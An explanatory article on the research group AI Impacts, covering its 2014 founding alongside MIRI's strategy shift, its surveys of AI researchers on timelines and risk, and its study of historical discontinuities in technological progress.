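# AI Impacts: its founding in 2014 and the separation of AI forecasting from technical alignment research

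## How did AI Impacts begin, and why was forecasting kept apart from alignment research?

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive, how fast it will develop and what will follow. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. It is best known for its surveys of AI researchers and for a study of sudden jumps in the history of technology. The group has its own staff and research agenda, but it has worked at an older organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also receives donations on its behalf.

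AI Impacts works on AI forecasting. Grace uses that term to include how much warning people will get and which kinds of AI will reach human-level ability first, as well as predicted dates. Technical alignment research is the attempt to work out how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. MIRI called its own version "Friendly AI research" in 2013 and 2014, and most of it consisted of logic and proofs. Forecasters are more likely to work with hardware prices, historical records and expert opinion. The two fields are connected because forecasts bear on how long alignment researchers have and what sort of system they should prepare for.

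MIRI is a nonprofit founded in 2000 and called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In the years around AI Impacts' founding, Luke Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director and Eliezer Yudkowsky its most prominent researcher. Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and often took part in MIRI's mathematics workshops. Grace, whose background is in human ecology and philosophy, had been doing research for MIRI since at least 2013.

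### MIRI's turn to mathematics

MIRI used to divide its effort between research, training in rational thinking and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By early 2013 it had spun the training out into a separate organisation and Singularity University had taken over the conference. That April, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards mathematics.

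The post sorted MIRI's past research into three categories. Expository research meant writing up clearly what a few experts already knew but had left in conversations and mailing lists. Strategic research, which included forecasting, meant working out how technologies will evolve and which interventions look most promising. Friendly AI research meant developing the theory of an AI that could improve itself while keeping humane values. Within Friendly AI, MIRI preferred problems that mathematicians could already state precisely over philosophical ones such as how to extrapolate human values. One example was the "Löbian obstacle", which arises when a system that acts only on what it can prove has to prove that a modified version of itself is trustworthy.

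MIRI offered three reasons for spending more on this mathematics than on strategy. First, good strategic research was hard to buy, since few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because the people who had done most of the thinking had not written it down. Second, MIRI believed it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory and MIRI's workshops had become a hub for others. Third, mathematics won academic attention more easily. Work on AI strategy crosses disciplines, has to speculate, and depends on assumptions that many researchers reject, whereas a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. The evidence for this third claim was one episode, in which the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians commented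 on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. That is weak support for a general rule, though the contrast is plausible.

All of this concerned how best to use MIRI's own money and people, not whether forecasting mattered. MIRI wrote that more strategic research would have high value if the quality was high, and one staff researcher, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it.

Muehlhauser came closer to a case for separation in another 2013 post, MIRI's *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's.) The "impact experts" would forecast AI progress, predict its effects on society and identify useful interventions, while the "Friendly AI experts" would design mathematical architectures for trustworthy systems. Muehlhauser wanted both to meet a demanding standard of expertise, namely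 reliably superior performance on representative tasks, as measured in chess by ratings. The mathematicians could reasonably be tested by whether they produced new results, but Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had found a reliable method of long-term technological forecasting and that experts and laypeople alike were particularly bad at predicting AI. Forecasters improve through regular feedback, but predictions about events decades away provide very little of it. The proposed remedies were to state numerical probabilities, average many people's forecasts, and break a large question into parts, some of which might resolve sooner.

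Muehlhauser ended the post by saying that MIRI existed entirely to host both kinds of expert. He did not conclude that the two jobs should be managed separately, although jobs with such different training and measures of success might well do better that way.

MIRI was already paying Grace to do some forecasting. On 2 August 2013 it released *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a technical report she had written as a visiting researcher. The report compiled data on how much programs had improved at a task when the hardware stayed fixed. The six domains were logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring, mixed integer programming (a type of optimisation problem) and some forms of machine learning (MIRI, 2013). Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The data were often noisy, but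 improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years. MIRI wanted the figures because Yudkowsky had been asking how quickly an AI could use its own intelligence to improve itself, and past returns on algorithm research are one of the few measurable things that bear on this question.

The experience of 2013 seems to have made Muehlhauser more pessimistic about gaining strategic insight by funding research. In MIRI's February 2014 review of the previous year's strategic and expository research, he wrote that Yudkowsky's paper had made Grace's report possible, but that MIRI had still needed to commission the report. He also found that research aimed at learning new things usually shifted MIRI's views only slightly. He guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on one strategically important variable. Such an update comes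 from evidence that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival, and it would move someone who thought the two equally probable to about 67 percent confidence in the favoured one.

He proposed that MIRI stop conducting large strategic projects itself and instead write up what insiders already knew, interview experts, and describe open questions for other people to examine. Each interview would take a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis post. He had graduate students in mind for the open questions because many of them, unlike professors, were asking MIRI for topics.

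MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014) went further in the same direction. MIRI would finish a few pending strategic projects, then do less of this work and leave most of it to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It expected help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, if those two hired researchers, and from "some others". MIRI was more confident in its direction than it had been a year before. Its mathematical research had progressed in several areas, and it had heard that AI researchers who had come to take the risk seriously were asking what technical problems they could work on. Its main goals for the next six to twelve months were to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit people to do it and raise the money for it.

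### The argument for keeping them together

Muehlhauser made part of the case against a clean division between forecasting and alignment research. On 27 October 2013, he and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with three outsiders, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoc at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements the following January. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser explains why he changed his mind at the start of 2013 and came to favour technical research over strategy.

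Muehlhauser expected some strategic insights to come only from doing Friendly AI research. His example concerned AI designs that are close to ones that would serve human values. Some of these nearby designs may have worse results than an AI indifferent to people. How common they are matters a great deal for strategy, because it affects how dangerous a near miss would be. He expected to learn the answer by trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

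If he was right, a forecasting group that takes no part in technical work will miss something, though how much varies with the question. The layout of possible AI designs depends on how such systems work inside. But an economist or a historian can study whether computing hardware will keep getting cheaper, or how often a technology has leapt ahead of its previous trend, without building anything, and AI Impacts went on to choose mostly questions like these. The separation still had a drawback. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Grace was asked what research would best complement the group's own. She suggested similar empirical work by people with more expertise in AI, and said that AI Impacts clearly lacked that expertise.

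Muehlhauser also argued that technical problems attracted the ablest people more easily than strategy did, and he hoped some of them would then turn to strategy. He was already getting workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI strategy. Steinhardt objected that this was oversimplified, since people have different relevant skills and mathematicians may not have the best ones for the job.

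Christiano's path seems to support Muehlhauser's view. In October 2013 he was developing a probabilistic logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop the previous November, and within a year he had co-founded a forecasting project. But this is only one case, and the mathematics may have had little to do with his move into forecasting. Pablo Stafforini, introducing him in the 2014 interview *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, noted that he had also written on topics of interest to effective altruists, with a focus on the far future.

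### From comparing causes to forecasting AI

The founders' account of how AI Impacts began starts with philanthropy. Both belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. A central activity of the movement is cause prioritisation, which means comparing broad areas, such as global health and the prevention of catastrophes, to see where money and effort would achieve the most. In *Cause prioritization research*, Grace (2014) reported a brief investigation into who was doing this work, who funded it and who used it. She carried it out with help from the researcher Nick Beckstead, and they spoke with eight people.

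Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, also questioned Christiano about cause prioritisation by email on 26 March 2014. In 80,000 Hours' *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research*, he defines it very broadly, as all research that helps people choose which general areas to look into for the best philanthropic impact. The topic was relevant to MIRI's work. A month earlier, in the review of MIRI's 2013 research, Muehlhauser had described strategic research as the part of cause prioritisation that deals with superintelligence.

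According to AI Impacts, the group grew out of an experiment in comparing philanthropic causes through structured arguments and repeated discussion. Grace told Filan that she and Christiano were writing what they called structured cases in Workflowy, a program for making nested bulleted lists. At the top of a case was a claim such as "AI is risky" or "AI is the biggest problem". The claims that supported it were listed underneath, each with its own supporting claims a level further down. Anyone who accepted the lower claims was supposed to accept the one above them. A reader who rejected the conclusion could find which claim directly beneath it they disagreed with, and continue down until they reached the root of the disagreement.

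The idea is attractive because people arguing about AI often dispute a conclusion when they really disagree about an earlier premise. But Grace said it was hard to do in Workflowy and very annoying to look at, and AI Impacts later called the format "fragile". Part of the problem was probably the rule that the claim above has to follow from the claims below. This requires listing every premise, and leaves no natural place for evidence that only makes the conclusion somewhat more likely, as most evidence about the future of AI does.

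So the founders gave each claim its own page, with a statement at the top and the supporting evidence underneath. At about the same time, they changed the structure by linking the pages in what they called a "knowledge web", where a weak page does less damage than a missing premise does in a tree. But the structure became looser, and Grace told Filan in 2021 that the site still lacked many of the top-level pages needed to make sense of the detailed ones.

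They also stopped comparing causes in general and concentrated on AI risk. AI Impacts says they did so because people had done little to research or document the considerations, despite their importance to many decisions, including the founders' own, and because there was an "apparent wealth of useful projects".

That last phrase is hard to square with MIRI's experience, since Muehlhauser had written only months before that humanity had already picked most of the low-hanging fruit. They were probably counting different things. Muehlhauser was asking what would change the mind of someone who had thought about superintelligence for years, while Grace and Christiano were asking what a careful outsider could find in writing. MIRI agreed with them on that point, and had complained in 2013 that most of the existing analysis was unwritten. Grace's description of the group's method fits this reading.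 She told Filan that a back-of-the-envelope calculation can often settle a good deal, that people were not using such calculations, and that after doing one it is usually right to move on to the next question. Such work takes few resources and requires neither a mathematician nor a long apprenticeship with insiders.

A first version of the website was public by the end of the summer. Muehlhauser (2014) announced in *MIRI's September newsletter*, dated 1 September, that Christiano and Grace had launched it. Some catalogues, including the entry in EA Forum's *AI Impacts*, date the newsletter to 1 July 2014, which cannot be right because Muehlhauser also reported in it that a fundraising drive had finished on 15 August.

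The relaunch came in January 2015. MIRI's *An improved "AI Impacts" website* explains that MIRI had received a donation specifically to improve the site, and had worked with the two founders to move the old content to a sturdier platform and revise some of it. Grace (2015) introduced the project on 9 January in *The AI Impacts Blog*, giving two premises. The first was that the details of AI's arrival matter, since having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, as is a transition lasting a week from one lasting a decade. The second was that available data and reasoning can substantially improve people's guesses about those details. She described the site as, for the time being, something like a brief encyclopedia of "semi-original AI forecasting research". Part of the older project survived in one stated aim, which was to help people judge whether preparing for advanced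 AI deserved priority over other pressing problems.

### How separate it was

In February 2014, MIRI's director wanted other people to take up open strategic questions. In June, MIRI planned to withdraw from most of that work, and by September a MIRI research assistant and a regular workshop participant had a website devoted to it. This timing is consistent with MIRI having set up AI Impacts to carry out its division of labour, but doesn't establish that it did.

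No document found so far attributes the founding of AI Impacts to MIRI's strategy. AI Impacts traces its origin to the experiment with structured arguments and doesn't mention MIRI's strategy as a factor. MIRI's June plan named three institutes that might take over strategic research, but did not mention AI Impacts. It mentioned Christiano only as a workshop participant who ran a programme that MIRI helped to fund. The omission is weak evidence, since the AI Impacts website may not have existed yet and "some others" could include almost anyone. Still, the better-supported reading is that MIRI's retreat from strategic research left room for a project that Grace and Christiano had arrived at independently. MIRI then supported the project.

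AI Impacts may have begun as Grace and Christiano's own venture, but both already had ties to MIRI. Another common account, in which the project started independently and found a home at MIRI later, is wrong about the people involved. Grace had written a forecasting report for MIRI in 2013 and was on its staff in March 2014, and MIRI was still calling her a part-time researcher at the relaunch. Christiano was a MIRI research associate, and MIRI described him as a frequent collaborator.

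AI Impacts also appears to be legally part of MIRI, although the EA Forum entry calls it "a nonprofit organization", which most readers would take to mean a registered charity. AI Impacts asks donors to make cheques payable to MIRI and to write "For AI Impacts" on the memo line, and MIRI flags online donations for the group automatically. This is the usual pattern of fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives a project's grants and gives it a legal and administrative home, and the government treats the two as one entity. In the comments under *EA orgs legal structure inhibits risk taking and information*, a 2023 LessWrong post, one reader stated that AI Impacts "is legally MIRI". Another added that the two share accounting but typically raise money separately and, as far as the commenter could tell, do not work together. Forum comments are poor evidence on a point of law,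 but these agree with the instructions to donors, and nothing in the record points to a separate charity at any date. MIRI was taking money for the project by January 2015.

MIRI's reasons for favouring mathematics all concerned how to spend its own research budget. A donor who noted on a cheque that the money was for AI Impacts paid for forecasting without drawing on that budget, so MIRI could host the work and still keep to its plan.

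## What did the surveys of AI researchers find, and how did the group's position shape them?

AI Impacts has run four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has published results from the first three. Surveys suited the group because it lacked technical expertise and could use them to collect the judgments of people who had it.

### Who took part

AI Impacts worked with academics on its surveys from the start. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded (21 percent). Katja Grace and John Salvatier listed AI Impacts as their affiliation, and Grace also listed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The other three authors came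 from that institute and from Yale's political science department. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in July 2018.

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022. It wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, because it was sharing the address list with another survey team. Of these, 738 (17 percent) responded. The group first published the results on its own website.

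In October 2023 AI Impacts widened the survey to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of five conferences or in one journal. It offered each person $50, after a pilot in which paid invitations had a much higher response rate. The 2,778 respondents made up 15 percent of those it reached. Researchers at the universities of Bonn and Oxford worked on this round with AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out as a preprint in January 2024 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and as a journal article, which also covers the 2022 survey, in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

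### How individual answers become a date

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and the probability of HLMI by then. Someone might give 10 percent within 10 years, 50 percent within 30 and 90 percent within 80.

To turn three points into a whole curve, the researchers used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters that can represent early or late, confident or uncertain forecasts. For each respondent they chose the cumulative curve that came closest to the three points, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability of HLMI by year t, and so on up to Fₙ(t) for the last, the combined forecast is the plain average:

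F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 percent.

This date may differ from the one a typical respondent would give. Suppose one of two respondents thinks HLMI is 90 percent likely within 30 years and the other thinks it is 10 percent likely. Their combined forecast is 50 percent at 30 years, whether the second respondent's own 50 percent date is 60 or 600 years away. Very late answers therefore have limited effect on the combined forecast. When people wrote "never" in 2023, the researchers entered 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

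### What researchers expected, and how the wording changed it

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that every occupation is automatable | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The expected date of HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that time. Respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full 2023 group, so the wider sample does not seem to explain the shift.

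These dates reflect what researchers believed when surveyed, and some of their expectations proved far too cautious. In 2016 they thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Grace and colleagues note in the journal version that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2024. The Olympiad is a different contest, but it also consists of very hard problems with known solutions.

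The table's two rows of dates are hard to reconcile. In 2016 most respondents were asked about HLMI, while others were asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The first group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 45 years, and the second gave full automation of occupations the same chance within about 120 years. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it some 75 years later.

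Psychologists call this kind of difference, caused by a question's wording rather than its content, a framing effect. Estimates for a single job showed a similar contradiction. Respondents with a first degree from North America gave 74 years for machines to outperform people at every task, but about 124 years for the automation of AI researchers.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was still about 70 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. They point out that the two questions differed in more than wording. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the question on all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could well lead respondents to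 give a later date for all occupations.

A smaller gap comes from how respondents were asked for their forecasts. In every survey, about half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, such as the number of years until HLMI was 50 percent likely. The rest received fixed years and supplied probabilities. Both methods sample the same probability curve, so their results should agree. In 2023, however, people who supplied years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while people who supplied probabilities gave it the same chance within 34. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2016. They found no clear guidance in earlier research on which method is more accurate, so they averaged the two, and the later surveys also used the average.

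The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between answers that point to 2040 and to 2057, and a third way of asking the question gives 2116. The change between surveys is more informative than any single date, because the group asked nearly the same questions each time and all the dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. For 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that the researchers compared with 2016, however, the forecast dates were later in 2023.

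### The 5 percent figure

Nearly all respondents also divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5 percent in all three surveys. The mean in 2023 was 9 percent, down from 14 percent the year before.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys added more direct questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on which version of the question respondents received. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

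The question's wording covered lasting disempowerment as well as death, but many people have taken the result as a 5 percent risk of extinction. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that it is unclear what respondents had in mind. Some wrote in about other dangers.

### Were the respondents unusually worried?

*Scientific American* published an essay titled "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", and the suspicion behind such criticism is reasonable. About 85 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part, and the group that ran the survey was concerned with AI risk and based at an institute devoted to it. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the median would overstate the field's worry.

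The organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They also used public information to compare random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond, and those who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others did, so a more representative sample would probably have given an earlier date.

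Grace's FAQ reports that 95 percent of people who answered any questions in the 2023 survey finished it, and that respondents answered on average 96 percent of the ordinary questions they saw. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median answer to that question would still be 5 percent. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73 percent finished.

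Her best evidence that committed activists cannot account for the result comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent, and people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their views on it.

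A milder bias is harder to exclude. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, they would make up only half of those contacted, and the true median would be close to falling below 5 percent. Response rates of 17 percent for them and 13 percent for the others would be enough. There is no evidence that concern affected response rates this much, and the vague invitation makes it less likely. But the demographic comparisons cannot rule it out, because they don't measure researchers' opinions about AI.

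In a 2019 academic survey, Baobao Zhang, one of the 2016 team, and other researchers asked machine learning researchers about the same five outcomes. About 20 percent responded, and the median probability they gave for extremely bad outcomes was 2 percent. Since the median might differ this much between surveys, "a few percent" is a safer description of the typical view than exactly 5.

Respondents may also be poor at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events. Grace doubts that this explains the survey result. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny and wants to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1 percent, and respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

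The December 2024 reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), examines a different weakness, the method of combining individual answers into one forecast. AI Impacts announced the work with new charts and open-source code, so other people can now check how much the dates depend on choices such as the gamma curve. But reanalysing existing answers cannot show what people who did not respond would have said.

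Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they are better used to prompt dedicated analysis than as exact numbers to act on. She still values them because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and because the answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. The second reason is stronger, because it only requires the survey to measure accurately what researchers think.

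### What the group's position contributed

MIRI had little visible role in the surveys. Neither journal paper lists it as an author's affiliation. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the later ones.

In 2022 Grace sent out survey invitations with various combinations of the names and logos of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. She saw no systematic effect from the affiliations, and the logos she tried all drew initial response rates of 8 or 9 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that the group's separate name helped with recruitment because a survey from MIRI itself could have put sceptics off. But she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, so this was not a careful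 experiment. It also preceded MIRI's turn to public advocacy, after which its name may have had more effect.

The interests of AI Impacts, which was close to alignment researchers, probably influenced the questions more than the answers. Each survey summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at present than other problems in AI.

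Repeating the same questions has been one of the project's strengths. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions matched those of 2016 and 2022, which Grace presents as a way to measure change accurately. Although she does not say so, independence from a university may have helped make this possible, since academic careers depend on new findings and a repeated survey is hard to present as one. The group also published the anonymised data and the full set of questions.

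AI Impacts still relied on universities. Oxford and Yale researchers helped design and analyse the first survey, and the University of Bonn's ethics committee approved the later project. A small nonprofit is unlikely to have its own ethics committee, so AI Impacts may have needed Bonn's for practical reasons as well as for credibility, but the published accounts do not discuss this.

Grace writes that the group releases results before a journal accepts them because journal publication is "costly and slow" and survey results about AI are more interesting sooner. The journal version of the 2023 survey appeared two years after the fieldwork, about the same delay as for the 2016 survey, but the time to a preprint fell from nearly 11 months to about 10 weeks.

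Early release let the findings reach the public while they were fresh, but coverage was not always accurate. Pillay (2024) wrote in a *TIME* profile of Grace that the researchers all agreed on the need to prioritise AI safety research. In the survey, 70 percent wanted society to prioritise it more, up from 49 percent in 2016.

The group is free to publish quickly but has not always done so. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data, and Grace replied on 30 July that the results of the group's 2024 survey "should be out soon". In her October FAQ, she still described them as coming soon, and the group's blog did not list them in May 2026.

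Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That survey has no established link to AI Impacts. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower one and 39 percent a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since then, but the comparison deserves little confidence because the two questions were worded differently and the group's own surveys showed framing effects.

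## How did the group study sudden jumps in technology?

AI Impacts' longest historical project began with the question of whether AI will pass human level in a sudden jump or through steady progress. A jump would leave people less time to prepare and could shift a great deal of power to whoever made it. If progress is steady, forecasters can learn more from existing trends.

Nobody can look up whether AI is likely to surpass human level in a spurt, so Grace broke the question into smaller ones. When she introduced the project in January 2015, she moved from that question to whether AI software often progresses in jumps, then to when technology of any kind does, and finally to why nuclear weapons were such a jump in the power of explosives. Each question is easier to research than the one before it, but further from AI.

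### Why nuclear weapons were a jump

The following month, Grace (2015) took up the nuclear question in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, starting from physics. Older explosives release chemical energy, while nuclear materials typically store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram, and almost nothing lies in between.

A more powerful principle doesn't guarantee a jump. Jet-propelled cars can go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first ones to take the land speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals, and they kept improving after that. Grace argued that nuclear weapons could not have started out weak in the same way, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

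A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. Someone replied that Grace probably meant power per unit of weight, and that the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons on this measure. AI Impacts' later case study, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction. Grace's point about the energy gap seems secure, but the role of critical mass is less clear.

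Grace explained how such cases relate to AI in a 2018 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *How well can we actually predict the future?* She said people who expect a jump in AI usually have a theory about why, such as that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. Researchers can then check whether other technologies with that feature have tended to jump.

### Measuring a jump in years

Explosives, bridges and ships have no common unit, so the group measured the size of each jump in time. It calculated how much earlier the technology reached the new value than it would have on the old trend.

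AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* includes a simple example. Five years ago, a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Many technologies grow by a percentage each year, and for them the calculation uses logarithms:

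size in years = ln(new value / old value) / ln(1 + annual growth rate) − years since the last data point

A jump measured in years of earlier progress appears larger when that progress was slower. For example, if an invented measure grows 2 percent a year and then jumps sevenfold at once, the jump equals ln 7 / ln 1.02, or about 98 years of progress. The same jump would equal about 196 years if the measure had been growing at 1 percent a year, and only about 50 years at 4 percent.

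The group called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large", so the invented example falls just short of "large". It also called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. The group meant this label to exclude cases where the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that almost any new point could look surprising.

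### What the group found

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for historical data, which ruled out many candidates. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced a large, robust jump.

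| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
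| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The group's finished case study puts the nuclear jump at about 7,000 years, though people still repeat the figure of 6,000 that Grace gave in the 2018 interview. In 2018 she knew of only about four notable discontinuities, but she later wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large ones were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)" (Grace, 2020).

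Some famous inventions were less abrupt than their reputations suggest. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds ginned per person per day. Grace did not count this jump as robust because the data are poor. Two obscure earlier gins look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, probably because records of the machines before them are missing. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years afterward.

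For penicillin, the group found no jump in American syphilis cases or deaths. The steepest fall in deaths came slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Penicillin was much less unpleasant to take than the previous treatment, but that treatment had been such an improvement that people nicknamed it the "magic bullet". The researchers had no good figures for the total burden of treatment, so a jump there remains possible.

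The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is more useful for thinking about AI because it shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until 1919, so the transatlantic speed record jumped by sixteen years of improvement at once. Grace makes a similar argument about intercontinental missiles, and adds that someone following the trends in rocketry could plausibly have predicted that jump.

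### How often do jumps happen?

Of the 38 trends, 32 percent had at least one large, robust jump. Such jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of progress. The second figure is more relevant to AI because human level is one point on a long scale, so the chance that AI jumps past it depends on how much of the scale jumps cover.

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so neither figure is a simple frequency, and the group describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent check on LessWrong, found 12 apparent big jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of them survived closer study, 8 percent of the technologies would have a large, robust jump, and the post's author suspected that even this was too high. That percentage is not strictly comparable with the one from AI Impacts, which counts trends rather than technologies,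 but one would expect a less selective sample to give a lower figure.

The results also depend heavily on what the researchers measured. The first transatlantic telegraph needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons gave no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The case study estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, even without its share of the development costs, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

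AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference arises because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually many small ones to find. The wider results fit this idea. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A prediction that AI will jump therefore needs to specify a measure, because a jump in a test score would not necessarily mean a jump in economic value.

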